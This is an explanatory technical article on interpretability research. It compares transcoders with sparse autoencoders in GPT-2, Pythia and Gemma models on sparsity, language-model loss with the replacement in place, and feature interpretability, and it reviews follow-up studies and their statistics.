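# Transcoders compared with sparse autoencoders in Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024): sparsity, fidelity and interpretability

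## What transcoders and sparse autoencoders are, and why they were compared

Transcoders and sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are auxiliary neural networks that researchers use to study the internal computations of a language model. This work is part of mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain a network's behavior by the individual computations inside it. Both tools re-express the model's internal activity, which consists of long vectors of numbers, as a short list of components that a person may be able to interpret. An SAE rebuilds the vector found at a single point in the model from a few such components. A transcoder instead describes a step of computation, by predicting the output vector of one of the model's layers from its input vector.

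In June 2024, Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda compared transcoders with sparse autoencoders (SAEs) in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*. They used GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model with about 120 million parameters, and two models from the openly released Pythia family, with 410 million and 1.4 billion parameters. They found that transcoders did as well as SAEs or better. The layer that a transcoder imitates helps explain why they ran the comparison and why a tie would have satisfied them.

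### MLP layers and their neurons

A transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps one vector for each token. These vectors pass through a stack of blocks. In each block, an attention layer brings in information from earlier tokens, and an MLP layer (short for multilayer perceptron) processes every token's vector separately through a layer of nonlinear neurons. Neither layer overwrites the vector. Each adds its output to it:

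x_mid = x + attention(x and the tokens before it)

x_next = x_mid + MLP(x_mid)

In the Pythia models the two layers work in parallel, so the MLP layer takes x as input rather than x_mid. Either way, a token's vector at any depth is the sum of its starting value and everything earlier layers have added. Researchers call this running sum the residual stream.

A neuron in an MLP layer computes a weighted sum of its inputs and applies a nonlinear function such as ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive numbers unchanged. The result scales a fixed vector that the neuron adds to the layer's output. Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they activate on several unrelated kinds of input, which makes it hard to interpret a layer one neuron at a time. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023), an Anthropic study of a one-layer language model,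 describes a neuron that activates on academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

A common explanation is superposition, in which the network represents more features of the data than it has neurons by assigning each feature its own combination of neurons. This can work as long as each feature is rare. Suppose the network stores two features in a single number h, the first as a positive value and the second as a negative one. Since the two seldom occur together, ReLU(h) recovers the first and ReLU(−h) recovers the second. In their survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) report that in this two-feature case, as the features become rarer, a ReLU readout recovers both almost perfectly, whereas every linear readout leaves at least half of each feature's variance unexplained. They also caution that polysemantic neurons can arise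 without superposition, if the feature directions do not overlap but also do not line up with individual neurons.

Recent evidence suggests that neurons are easier to interpret than this account implies. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, examined a late layer of Google's Gemma 3 4B and found that a neuron's strongest activations were about as coherent as a transcoder feature's, but that coherence dropped noticeably over the neuron's full range of activation. In 2024, most researchers in the field considered polysemanticity enough reason to look for a different unit of analysis.

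### Two networks of the same form

That unit is the feature, an entry in a learned dictionary. The dictionary contains many more directions than the vector has dimensions, and the aim is to approximate each vector using only a few of them. Sparsity makes this problem solvable, because a short vector does not generally determine a longer one but may if nearly all of the longer vector's entries are zero. The dictionaries of Bricken and colleagues ranged from 512 to 131,072 features for a layer of 512 neurons.

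SAEs and transcoders build such a dictionary with the same two equations. For an input vector v:

z(v) = ReLU(W_enc v + b_enc)

output(v) = W_dec z(v) + b_dec

The first line is the encoder, which computes one activation per feature. The second is the decoder, which is linear. Each feature has an encoder vector (a row of W_enc) that determines how strongly it fires, and a decoder vector (a column of W_dec) that it adds to the output in proportion to its activation. "Feature" here means a unit of the dictionary, which may not correspond to anything the language model itself uses.

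The networks differ in what they receive and what they have to produce. Writing x for the vector that enters an MLP layer and y = MLP(x) for the vector that leaves it, there are three cases:

| Network | Input | Target | Training loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLP-input SAE | x | x | ‖x − SAE(x)‖² + λ1 ‖z(x)‖₁ |
| MLP-output SAE | y | y | ‖y − SAE(y)‖² + λ1 ‖z(y)‖₁ |
| Transcoder | x | y | ‖MLP(x) − TC(x)‖² + λ1 ‖z(x)‖₁ |

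The first term of each loss is the squared error between the model's output and a target. The target is the model's own input for an SAE and the MLP layer's output for a transcoder. *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) therefore treats SAEs and transcoders as one method with different pairs of input and target.

Dunefsky and colleagues write that transcoders and SAEs "differ only in their training objective." This is strictly true of a transcoder and an MLP-input SAE, which receive the same vector. An MLP-output SAE has the same target as the transcoder but a different input. The distinction matters because the researchers used MLP-output SAEs to measure the effect on the language model's loss, but an MLP-input SAE when people rated features.

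The second term of the loss is the sparsity penalty, which is the sum of the feature activations (their L1 norm) multiplied by a weight λ1. Researchers usually report sparsity as L0, the mean number of features active on a token, but L0 is hard to penalize directly because training uses gradient descent, which adjusts each weight according to how a tiny change in it would alter the loss. Lowering an activation from 2 to 1.99 reduces the L1 norm but does not change the number of active features, so L0 provides no gradient to follow. The L1 penalty adds λ1 to the loss for each unit of activation, so training pushes a feature toward zero unless the feature reduces the error by more than the penalty it adds. Raising λ1 therefore results in fewer active features and a worse approximation.

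Penalizing L1 instead of L0 has side effects. Training can lower the penalty without making activations sparser, because halving all the encoder's weights and biases while doubling the decoder vectors halves the penalty and leaves the output unchanged. Bricken and colleagues prevent this by holding every decoder vector at length one. The penalty also causes shrinkage. Because it depends on the size of activations as well as their number, it pulls even useful activations below the values that would give the best reconstruction. Shi and colleagues list later activation rules that control L0 more directly, including TopK, which keeps only the K largest activations, and JumpReLU, which zeroes any activation below a learned threshold. Dunefsky and colleagues used the original combination of ReLU and an L1 penalty.

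### A worked example

This example uses invented numbers and a network far smaller than any real one. The vector entering the MLP layer is x = (1, 2), and the layer's true output is y = (0.6, 1.8). The transcoder has three features and no biases, and λ1 is 0.01.

| Feature | Encoder vector | Weighted sum | Activation after ReLU | Decoder vector | Contribution to output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
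| 1 | (1, 0) | 1 | 1 | (0.5, 0) | (0.5, 0) |
| 2 | (0, 1) | 2 | 2 | (0, 1) | (0, 2) |
| 3 | (1, −1) | −1 | 0 | (1, 1) | (0, 0) |

Two features are active, so L0 on this token is 2. The transcoder's output is the sum of the contributions, (0.5, 2). It misses the true output by 0.1 in the first entry and 0.2 in the second, which gives a squared error of 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05. The activations sum to 3, so the penalty is 0.03 and the total loss is 0.08.

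An MLP-output SAE at the same layer would have (0.6, 1.8) as both its input and its target, and would never receive (1, 2). With the same encoder, and with the first decoder vector changed to (1, 0), its activations would be 0.6, 1.8 and 0. It would reproduce the target exactly, and its loss of 0.024 would come entirely from the penalty. This SAE copies its input entry by entry. Real SAEs can't do this because their vectors have hundreds or thousands of entries, and copying each one would keep far too many features active. Still, an SAE has an advantage that the transcoder lacks, because its input already contains the target.

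### What transcoders offer for circuit analysis

Dunefsky and colleagues mainly wanted to do circuit analysis, rather than to describe MLP outputs better. Circuit analysis means finding the small part of a model's computation that is responsible for a particular behavior. At the level of features, this involves finding which earlier features caused a later one to activate, then repeating the process for those earlier features, back toward the input.

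For transcoders, the answer to each such question has a simple form. A transcoder's output is a sum of decoder vectors, each scaled by its feature's activation. The residual stream carries that sum forward to later layers, where a later feature takes the dot product of the stream with its own encoder vector. Multiplying out the sum gives the direct contribution of earlier feature i to later feature j:

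(activation of i on this token) × (decoder vector of i · encoder vector of j)

The first factor varies with the text, while the second depends only on the weights. In the invented example, suppose a feature in a later layer has the encoder vector (1, 0.5). Its dot product with the decoder vector of feature 2 is 0.5, and feature 2 has an activation of 2, so the contribution is 1. On another text, where feature 2 has an activation of 0.4, the contribution falls to 0.2, but the dot product is still 0.5. A researcher can therefore study the connection between two features once, and then check how much it matters on a given input.

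SAEs do not allow this through an MLP layer. An SAE feature before the layer affects an SAE feature after it through the layer's neurons, and each neuron's sensitivity to a change in its input depends on the nonlinearity and on the input itself. SAE features also tend to combine a great many neurons, so there are many nonlinearities to track. Standard attribution methods can estimate one feature's influence on another, but only for one input at a time. Dunefsky and colleagues give the example of a feature for Polish surnames. An experiment on a single text might show that this feature helps to activate some feature after the MLP layer. It would not show whether English surnames would do the same, or whether there are texts on which the Polish surname feature fires and the later feature does not. Averaging over many texts gives a more general answer but loses information about individual texts.

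Shi and colleagues state the conditions on the formula. It covers only later features that are already active and ignores the threshold they had to cross, so it does not establish that one feature makes another fire. It also treats the attention pattern as fixed. Most importantly for the comparison with SAEs, the fixed dot product is a property of the transcoder, and of the language model only to the extent that the transcoder matches the MLP layer. A transcoder with poor fidelity would produce clean circuits that describe the wrong computation, and nobody could read the circuits if the features were uninterpretable.

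### Why a price seemed likely

The comparison with SAEs therefore tested whether researchers would have to give up sparsity, fidelity or interpretability to use the new form of circuit analysis. Transcoders only needed to match SAEs on these measures. *DifFRACT* (2026), which presents a circuit-tracing method for the image generator FLUX.1[schnell], later ran the same kind of check. It reports a comparable or modestly better tradeoff for transcoders in all six configurations tested, with only the training objective differing.

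Earlier proposals had not settled how transcoders compare with SAEs. Marks and Mueller (2023), in *Some open-source dictionaries and dictionary learning infrastructure*, tried transcoders under the name "MLP stretchers" at Max Li's suggestion, but dropped them although the results seemed decent. Adly Templeton and colleagues proposed them again in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) and stressed their benefit for circuit analysis, but could not yet say whether their features were better or worse than those of an SAE.

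There was good reason to expect transcoders to do worse than SAEs. An MLP-output SAE is given the vector it has to reconstruct and only needs to re-express it with a few features. A transcoder has to compute the MLP layer's output from the layer's input, reproducing in one sparse step what the layer does with all of its neurons. In an April 30 forum post, *Transcoders enable fine-grained interpretable circuit analysis for language models*, Dunefsky (2024) writes that the authors had initially thought transcoders faced the more complicated optimization problem, and were surprised to find parity between the two on GPT-2 small. The only disadvantage relative to SAEs mentioned in the post is practical, since training a transcoder requires activations from both sides of the MLP layer.

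The SAE's advantage of receiving its target as input may be smaller than it looks. An MLP layer's output is a sum of contributions from its neurons, and an SAE has to infer those contributions from the sum alone. A transcoder starts from the same input as the neurons and has a similar form, with weighted sums followed by a nonlinearity and a linear output. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) report a case where this similarity appears to outweigh the SAE's advantage. They built a small language model in which exactly 8 of the 8,192 neurons in each MLP layer activate on any token, then trained a transcoder and an MLP-output SAE on one of those layers, with the same number of features and the same sparsity. The transcoder's normalized squared error was 0.01, against 0.038 for the SAE. This setting favors transcoders, since the layer is itself sparse and a transcoder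 of that size could in principle reproduce it almost exactly. The MLP layers of GPT-2 and Pythia activate densely, and how much having to compute the target increases a transcoder's error on them remains an empirical question.

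## Language-model loss with the replacement in place

Dunefsky and colleagues judged the fidelity of a transcoder or SAE by how much the replacement harms the language model's predictions, rather than by squared error. Squared error measures how closely the replacement matches an MLP layer's output, but it counts errors in every direction equally, whether or not later layers use that direction.

### How the measurement works

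They first ran the intact model on a large sample of text and recorded its next-token cross-entropy. This is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, averaged over all tokens and measured in nats. A model that always gave the right token a probability of 5% would have a loss of 3.0 nats, and at 4% its loss would be 3.2. They then ran the model on the same text with one change. At a single MLP layer, the output of the SAE or transcoder took the place of the layer's own output, and all later layers worked from the altered residual stream. The cost of the replacement is the difference:

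rise in loss = spliced-in loss − intact loss

With an MLP-output SAE, the original MLP layer still has to run, whereas a transcoder replaces it entirely. If both give the same loss, the transcoder has replaced more of the model's computation.

Both SAEs and transcoders can reach a lower loss by using more features, so a single loss value for each method would be weak evidence of which is better. Dunefsky and colleagues trained several networks of each kind with different sparsity penalties (λ1) and plotted each network's spliced-in loss against its L0, the average number of active features. The better method has the lower loss at the same L0. Comparing networks with the same λ1 would be misleading, because the same penalty can give an SAE and a transcoder very different L0 values.

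The chart also has two reference lines, the loss of the intact model as the best case and the loss under mean ablation as the worst. Mean ablation replaces the layer's output with its average over the dataset, so the layer contributes the same vector whatever the text. Neither line is a strict limit, because a badly trained network could raise the loss more than mean ablation does, and a replacement can occasionally lower it. *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024), which presents a large collection of SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models, reports that inserting an SAE into a chat-tuned model sometimes lowered the loss on users' prompts. The paper's explanation is that chat tuning does not train a model to predict what users write.

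### Why the differences are so small

For GPT-2 small, the two reference lines and the losses for every SAE and transcoder all lie between about 3.60 and 3.68 nats. Across that range, the geometric mean probability of the correct token falls only from about 2.7% to 2.5%, so removing all variation in this layer's output barely harms the model.

Dunefsky's April forum post suggests that this is because OpenAI trained GPT-2 small with dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training and may have led the model to develop backups. Lieberum and colleagues give the more general reason that one MLP layer usually supplies a small fraction of the residual stream, so even a large error in its output only slightly changes what later layers receive. They observed the same pattern in Gemma 2, where SAEs on single layers' outputs raised the loss less than SAEs on the residual stream,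 although both left similar fractions of variance unexplained.

A low spliced-in loss is thus weak evidence of fidelity unless one compares it with the cost of ablation:

share recovered = (ablated loss − spliced-in loss) / (ablated loss − intact loss)

In an example with round numbers close to those for GPT-2 small, the loss is 3.60 with the layer intact and 3.68 with it ablated. A replacement with a loss of 3.62 recovers 75% of the layer's contribution, and one with a loss of 3.63 recovers 62.5%. The difference of 0.01 nats would be negligible for the model as a whole, but it is an eighth of the layer's contribution.

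### The June 2024 experiment

Dunefsky and colleagues trained transcoders and MLP-output SAEs on one layer of each of three models. They chose MLP outputs for the SAEs because researchers usually train MLP SAEs on them. Each transcoder and SAE had 32 times as many features as the model's residual stream has dimensions. The table gives the settings, with layers numbered from zero.

| Model | Layer | Features | λ1 for transcoders (×10⁻⁵) | λ1 for MLP-output SAEs (×10⁻⁵) | L0 axis | Loss axis (nats) |
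|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 8 | 24,576 | 6, 8, 10, 12, 14, 17, 20, 25 | 10, 12, 14, 17, 20, 25 | 0–140 | 3.60–3.68 |
| Pythia-410M | 15 | 32,768 | 2, 3, 4, 5.5, 7 | 7, 8.5, 10 | 0–250 | 3.32–3.42 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 15 | 65,536 | 1.8, 2.5, 3.5 | 3.2, 3.8, 5.5 | 10–70 | 3.10–3.17 |

The researchers trained each network on 60 million tokens, in passages of 128 tokens, with a learning rate of 2·10⁻⁵ and a single random seed. They did not restart dead features (those that had stopped activating), a step called resampling. They evaluated all the networks on the same 3.2 million tokens of OpenWebText, a public collection of web pages.

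On all three models, transcoders did as well as SAEs or better, and the gap seemed to widen on the larger models. For example, Pythia-410M had a loss of 3.35 nats with the λ1 = 5.5·10⁻⁵ transcoder in place, which used an average of 44 of its 32,768 features per token.

Sampling error in the evaluation is unlikely to explain the result, and it is a smaller source of uncertainty than training. If the loss on individual tokens had a standard deviation of 3 nats and the tokens were independent, the average loss over 3.2 million tokens would have a standard error below 0.002 nats. The evaluation used the same text for every network, so much of this error cancels when the networks are compared.

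The most serious of these is the learning rate. Dunefsky and colleagues chose it by testing values on transcoders, then used the same value for the SAEs because they lacked the computing power for a second search. They searched separately for suitable λ1 values, but they concede that SAEs with better settings might have outperformed the transcoders.

The apparent widening of the gap is even weaker evidence. It rests on one layer from each of three models, one of which comes from a different family. Each Pythia model has only three SAE points, so the SAE frontier is only roughly known. The gap would also widen if the shared learning rate suited SAEs less well as models grew, and the design doesn't rule this out.

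The lack of resampling could also matter. Features that never activate contribute nothing to the output, so if more features died in the SAEs than in the transcoders, some of the gap between them reflects a training problem that resampling can reduce.

### The pilot, and replacing every MLP layer

An earlier pilot, described in the April forum post, provides a partial check on the effect of the learning rate. It compared SAEs and transcoders on the same layer of GPT-2 small, using a learning rate of 4·10⁻⁴ for both, twenty times the value used in June. The two frontiers were almost the same, with transcoders slightly ahead, so parity on this layer did not depend on the June learning rate. There is no similar check for the Pythia models, where the reported advantage of transcoders was larger.

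In the pilot, the researchers also replaced all twelve MLP layers of GPT-2 small with transcoders at once. This is a much harder test because errors in one transcoder can affect the input of the next, and it matters for circuit analysis, which usually follows a computation through many layers. The loss rose from 3.59 to 4.23 nats, or to 4.06 when the first and last MLP layers were left intact. Transcoders at those two layers had higher squared errors than the others. In the post, the researchers suggest that GPT-2 small may use its first MLP layer to extend the representation of each token, but they give no firm explanation for the errors at the last layer.

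A rise of 0.64 nats means that the typical probability of the correct token fell by nearly half. The rise averages about 0.05 nats per layer over twelve layers, more than half the increase from ablating layer 8 entirely. This comparison is rough because the layers differ in importance, but it shows that a good single-layer result gives little reassurance about a whole circuit. The test had no SAE equivalent, so it can't show which method is better.

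Later work tried to reduce these accumulated errors with cross-layer transcoders. *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) defines them as having an encoder for each layer and approximating each MLP layer's output from the features of that layer and all earlier ones. A feature found early in the model can therefore contribute directly to many later layers without being found again at each. But when Anthropic researchers replaced a model's MLP layers with cross-layer transcoders in 2025, the result matched the original model's output in only about half of cases. Agreement on outputs is a different measure from loss, so this figure and the pilot's cannot be read as a trend.

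### The reversal on Gemma 2

In August 2024, two months after the original comparison, Lieberum and colleagues, including Nanda, reported the opposite result. They trained transcoders on the MLP layers of Gemma 2 2B and compared them with MLP-output SAEs on layers throughout the model. At the same L0, the transcoders raised the loss more than the SAEs did.

These networks used JumpReLU. If z is the weighted sum computed by a feature's encoder and θ is the feature's learned threshold, the activation is:

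JumpReLU(z) = z if z > θ, and 0 otherwise

Suppose three features have weighted sums of 0.3, 0.8 and 2.0. An ordinary ReLU keeps all three. JumpReLU with a threshold of 0.5 removes the first and leaves the others at 0.8 and 2.0. The training loss penalizes L0 directly, which avoids the shrinkage that an L1 penalty causes. L0 has no useful gradient, so training uses an estimate of how L0 would change near the threshold.

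The paper lists four possible reasons for the reversal. Transcoders may work less well than SAEs on larger models or newer architectures. JumpReLU may help SAEs more than it helps transcoders. The paper's transcoder code or the SAE code that Dunefsky and colleagues used may contain a mistake. Finally, other training details may favor SAEs, since the earlier study used a low learning rate and none of the methods for preventing dead features.

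The architectural explanation is plausible because Gemma 2 has gated MLP layers, in which each neuron multiplies two weighted sums of the input, one of them passed through a nonlinearity. A transcoder feature is linear in the input once it is active, so it can only approximate this product, which an SAE doesn't have to compute.

Lieberum and colleagues trained SAEs and transcoders the same way, with two exceptions. Each SAE's encoder started as the transpose of its decoder, so that each feature initially detected the same direction that it wrote. The SAEs also subtracted the decoder's bias from their input before encoding it. The transcoders used neither step, since neither makes sense when the input and output are different kinds of vector. The SAEs may have benefited from a better starting point.

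In some ways this is the stronger comparison. It covers layers throughout the model instead of one, and the standard SAEs with about 16,400 features were trained on 4 billion tokens, more than sixty times as many as in the June experiment. But it covers only one model, and because so many things changed at once, it cannot show which change reversed the result.

### TopK and skip transcoders

A third comparison helps narrow down the causes. In *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability*, Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose (2025) trained SAEs and transcoders on the same models and data. They mainly studied how interpretable the features are, but they also measured spliced-in loss. They used TopK, which keeps only the K largest activations. With K = 1, only the 2.0 in the example above would survive. TopK fixes L0 in advance, so it needs no sparsity penalty, whereas JumpReLU lets the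 number of active features vary from token to token.

They also introduced the skip transcoder, which adds a linear path from the input straight to the output:

output(x) = W_dec z(x) + b_dec + W_skip x

The matrix W_skip starts at zero, and training fills it in. The sparse features then only have to account for what a linear function of the input cannot. On Pythia-160M, the smallest model for which they give results here, the loss rose by the following percentages in two configurations:

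| Configuration | SAE | Transcoder | Skip transcoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1.10% | 1.23% | 0.73% |
| Second | 0.79% | 1.46% | 0.59% |

Plain transcoders raised the loss slightly more than SAEs in the first configuration and almost twice as much in the second. Skip transcoders did best, raising it by about a third less than SAEs in the first configuration and a quarter less in the second. They also beat SAEs on the larger models in the study. *Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability* (2025) works mainly with skip transcoders, partly because they fix this weakness of plain transcoders.

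Pythia-160M is smaller than either Pythia model in the June experiment, and its MLP layers are not gated. Plain transcoders can therefore do worse than SAEs without a large model, a gated architecture or JumpReLU. This makes it more likely that training methods, including activation rules that control L0 directly, are part of the explanation. But TopK does not always favor SAEs. Korznikov and colleagues also used it in their sparse language model, where transcoders had lower error than SAEs and matched the model's neurons more closely across several variants of the rule.

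The success of skip transcoders needs qualifying because a skip transcoder and an SAE with equal L0 are not equally sparse descriptions of the layer. L0 does not count the skip transcoder's linear path, which is dense and can carry part of the layer's output without any active features. Adding such a path to an SAE would be pointless, because the SAE's input and target are identical and the path could copy the vector perfectly without any features.

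For circuit analysis, the linear path does little harm. If an earlier feature i has decoder vector d, and a later feature j has encoder vector e, the extra contribution of i to j through the path is:

(activation of i on this token) × (e · W_skip d)

The second factor still depends only on the weights. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gemma Scope 2* that the path makes attributions cleaner, because the features no longer have to approximate a linear step and can represent what is new or nonlinear in the layer. The path's own contribution still needs an explanation, which a list of active features does not provide.

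Gemma Scope 2 (Google DeepMind, 2025) allows a more controlled comparison. It includes MLP-output SAEs, and transcoders with and without the linear path, for every layer of Gemma 3 models from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. Both come in dictionary sizes of about 16,000 and 256,000 features. McDougall and colleagues also replaced the usual sparsity penalty with one that pulls L0 toward a chosen target, either 10 or 100 for these sets. Researchers can therefore compare SAEs and transcoders at nearly equal L0 across five model sizes, which would test whether transcoders fall behind as models grow. For some layers and settings, the collection also includes networks trained from different random seeds, so researchers can check whether a gap of a few hundredths of a nat is larger than the variation between training runs.

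## Ratings of feature interpretability by people and by models

Circuit analysis with transcoders also depends on whether people can interpret the features, and interpretability has no standard measure comparable to spliced-in loss. Researchers either read the text on which a feature fires and judge whether it follows a pattern, or have a language model do this. Dunefsky and colleagues read the text for a small sample of features and found transcoders and SAEs about equally interpretable. Later tests used language models to judge many more features and found transcoders clearly more interpretable, but compared them with a different kind of SAE.

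### The blind rating

Dunefsky and colleagues drew 50 random features from a transcoder and 50 from an SAE, both at layer 15 of Pythia-410M. They thought this layer was late enough to contain complex features, but not so late that most features would concern the next token. For each feature, they found the passages in a subset of OpenWebText that activated it most. They then shuffled the 100 features and judged each one from its passages, without checking whether it came from the transcoder or the SAE until they had judged them all.

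The SAE in this test was trained on MLP inputs, unlike the MLP-output SAEs in the loss measurements. The researchers chose it because the rating depends on which text makes a feature fire. The encoder alone determines that, and a transcoder's encoder also takes the MLP layer's input. The test therefore gives no direct evidence about MLP-output SAEs, although the researchers conclude in the paper that transcoders improve on them.

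The pair also had similar sparsity and fidelity. The transcoder (λ1 = 5.5·10⁻⁵) had an L0 of 44.04 and a loss of 3.35 nats, and the SAE (λ1 = 7·10⁻⁵) had an L0 of 47.85 and a loss of 3.36 nats. Sparser networks tend to have more interpretable features, so a large gap in L0 would have biased the rating. The losses are not strictly comparable, because an MLP-input SAE reconstructs the layer's input, and the MLP layer presumably still ran on that reconstruction.

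| Rating | Transcoder | MLP-input SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretable | 41 | 38 |
| Maybe interpretable | 8 | 8 |
| Uninterpretable | 1 | 4 |
| Context-free (already counted as interpretable) | 6 | 16 |

A context-free feature fires on one or two particular tokens regardless of the surrounding text. The paper's appendix shows one that responds to the letters "oc" inside words such as "unequivocally" and "vocabulary". It also shows an ordinary interpretable feature, which fires on phrases describing short amounts of time. The rater marked another feature as uninterpretable. Its examples included "Whats" (as in WhatsApp), "Thanks" after the word "Advertisement", and the fragment "olog".

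### What 50 features per side can show

Dunefsky and colleagues conclude that transcoder features are approximately as interpretable as SAE features, and that this suggests transcoders carry no penalty. The paper gives no confidence intervals or significance tests for these counts, so the figures below are new calculations from them. The interpretable share is 82% for the transcoder and 76% for the SAE:

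difference = 0.82 − 0.76 = 0.06

standard error = √(0.82 × 0.18 / 50 + 0.76 × 0.24 / 50) ≈ 0.081

95% interval = 0.06 ± 1.96 × 0.081, or about −10 to +22 percentage points

Fisher's exact test gives p ≈ 0.62, which means that randomly dividing the same 100 ratings into two groups would produce a gap at least this large about 62% of the time. The result makes a severe disadvantage for transcoders unlikely, but it is compatible with anything from a moderate disadvantage to a large advantage. Detecting a true gap of 6 points with 80% probability would take about 720 features per group.

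The difference in context-free features is clearer, at 20 points (95% interval about 4 to 36 points, p ≈ 0.03). Of the transcoder's 50 features, 35 had an interpretable pattern that went beyond a fixed token, compared with 22 of the SAE's. But the number of context-free features was a side observation, and a Bonferroni correction for the table's four rows would raise the p-value to about 0.11.

A plausible reason for such a difference is that an MLP-input SAE has to reconstruct the whole vector entering the layer, including information about the current token that the layer may not use. A transcoder benefits only from features that help predict the layer's output, so its training favors token-identity features less. The rating does not test this explanation, but if it is correct, the count of interpretable features understates the transcoder's advantage for circuit analysis, because a feature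 that only identifies a token is easy to label but explains little about how the model uses context.

### Limits of the rating

The appendix refers to "the human rater", so apparently one member of the team judged all 100 features. With a single rater, it is impossible to tell how often another person would have agreed. The test also covers only one layer of one model, with one trained network of each kind. The intervals above account only for the random choice of features from those two networks, not for variation between training runs, and a second run might have given different counts.

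The rater also saw only a small part of each feature's behavior. An average feature in this transcoder fires on about 1,300 of every million tokens, and the rater judged it from the examples that activated it most strongly. *Circuit Insights* (2025) warns that a description based on top examples often reflects the activation pattern that dominates them and misses the feature's other patterns.

People also find patterns where a model has learned none. Shi and colleagues describe a 2021 experiment by Bolukbasi and colleagues on BERT, an early Google language model. Annotators looked for patterns in the sentences that most strongly activated a given direction in the model's final layer. They found patterns in 80% of the sets for the model's own coordinates and 82% of those for random directions, but in only 14% of sets of randomly chosen sentences. The setting is too different for a direct comparison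 with the 82% and 76% in the blind rating. Still, the experiment suggests that such percentages mean little on their own, and that comparing two networks under the same rater is more informative. Dunefsky and colleagues cite the BERT experiment and call their own rating method an imperfect but reasonable proxy.

The rating is also based only on when a feature fires, not on what its decoder vector adds to the output. This limit matters more for transcoders than for SAEs. In an MLP-input SAE, the encoder and decoder vectors belong to the same space, and a feature usually writes something close to what it detects. A transcoder feature may detect one thing and write another, and circuit analysis requires knowing both.

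The pilot survey in Dunefsky's April forum post covered the first 30 live features (those firing on more than one token in 10,000) of a transcoder at layer 8 of GPT-2 small. The researchers found a pattern in 29 of them (97%). Five always fired on a single token, four fired on different forms of one verb, and 20 followed more complex patterns. The survey had no SAE for comparison, and the researchers knew that the features came from a transcoder. The 97% looks much higher than the transcoder's 82% in the blind rating, but the survey reported no "maybe" category. Counting the "maybe" features as interpretable would bring the blind rating to 98% for the transcoder and 92% for the SAE.

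The paper also includes nine "blind case studies", in which the researchers used circuit analysis to guess what a GPT-2 small transcoder feature responds to before reading any of the text that activates it. They counted five successes, two near-successes and two failures, with no SAE for comparison.

### Scoring by language models

Automated scoring lets researchers test far more features than human rating does. One language model, the explainer, reads passages that activate a feature and writes a short explanation. Another, the scorer, uses the explanation to predict where the feature activates in new text. If the predictions are accurate, the feature follows a pattern that a short explanation can describe.

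In simulation, the oldest form of the prediction task, the scorer predicts how strongly the feature fires on each token, and the score is the correlation between these predictions and the true activations. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2024) introduced two tasks that need less compute, detection and fuzzing. In detection, the scorer decides whether the feature fires anywhere in a text. For example, it might be given the explanation "phrases describing short amounts of time" and the sentence "She left a few minutes later". In fuzzing, some words in the sentence are marked, and the scorer decides whether they are the ones that activate the feature. Here it should answer yes if "a few minutes" is marked and no if "She" is marked instead. An explanation that identifies the right words but not the right contexts can therefore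 do well on fuzzing and worse on detection.

Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose used this method to compare transcoders with MLP-output SAEs. Llama 3.1 70B was both the explainer and the scorer. For each feature, the explainer was given 40 passages of 32 tokens, four from each tenth of the feature's activation range. The scorer then judged 50 passages that activated the feature, spread over the whole range, and 50 that did not, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. Each average below covers about 500 features, and K is the number of active features per token.

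| Model | K | Fuzzing: SAE | Fuzzing: transcoder | Fuzzing: skip transcoder | Detection: SAE | Detection: transcoder | Detection: skip transcoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 32 | 74.6% | 85.4% | 86.4% | 70.2% | 78.7% | 80.9% |
| Pythia-160M | 64 | 71.8% | 83.7% | 86.9% | 67.2% | 77.5% | 81.1% |
| Pythia-410M | 32 | 78.4% | – | 89.5% | 72.7% | – | 83.8% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 32 | 77.2% | – | 85.7% | 71.7% | – | 79.4% |
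| Gemma 2 2B | 32 | 80.5% | – | 84.6% | 75.8% | – | 79.6% |

One of the two kinds of transcoder scored highest in every comparison. Transcoders also did better in simulation, with correlations on Pythia-160M at K = 32 of 0.46 for the plain transcoder and 0.28 for the SAE. Gaps of this size are too large to be explained by chance in which features were selected. Even if scores varied between features with a standard deviation of 15 points, the difference between two averages over 500 features would have a standard error below 1 point.

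Explanations of features became less accurate for all the networks as activations weakened, but accuracy fell more slowly for transcoders. This suggests that a transcoder feature's strongest activations are a better guide to the rest of its behavior than an SAE feature's are, which partly answers the worry about top examples.

Plain transcoders were tested only on Pythia-160M. The results on larger models are for skip transcoders, whose linear path may leave less for the features to represent. On Pythia-160M, that path added only about 1 to 4 points, so it cannot explain most of the gap over sparse autoencoders there. The skip transcoder's lead was smallest on Gemma 2 2B, at about 4 points on each task, but one model is not enough to show that the lead shrinks with model size.

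The advantage did not extend to every test of feature quality. Sparse probing measures how well a few features can classify text, for example by language or sentiment. On Gemma 2 2B, SAEs scored 0.9 to 4 points higher than skip transcoders at all three layers with results for both. Skip transcoders scored higher on the later layers of Pythia-160M. Probing may favor SAEs because they are trained to preserve all the information in a vector, while transcoders are not.

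### Why a near-tie and a clear win are compatible

The blind rating compared a transcoder with an MLP-input SAE, while the automated scores compared transcoders with MLP-output SAEs. A transcoder's features are computed from the layer's input. If such features are easier to describe than those computed from the layer's output, a transcoder could be about as interpretable as an MLP-input SAE and more interpretable than an MLP-output SAE.

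Some evidence supports this. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues found that SAEs on the residual stream scored higher than SAEs on MLP outputs, and an MLP layer's input is a rescaled copy of the residual stream. But they describe the difference as slight, whereas the transcoder's lead on Pythia-160M was 8 to 12 points, so the choice of SAE may explain only part of that lead.

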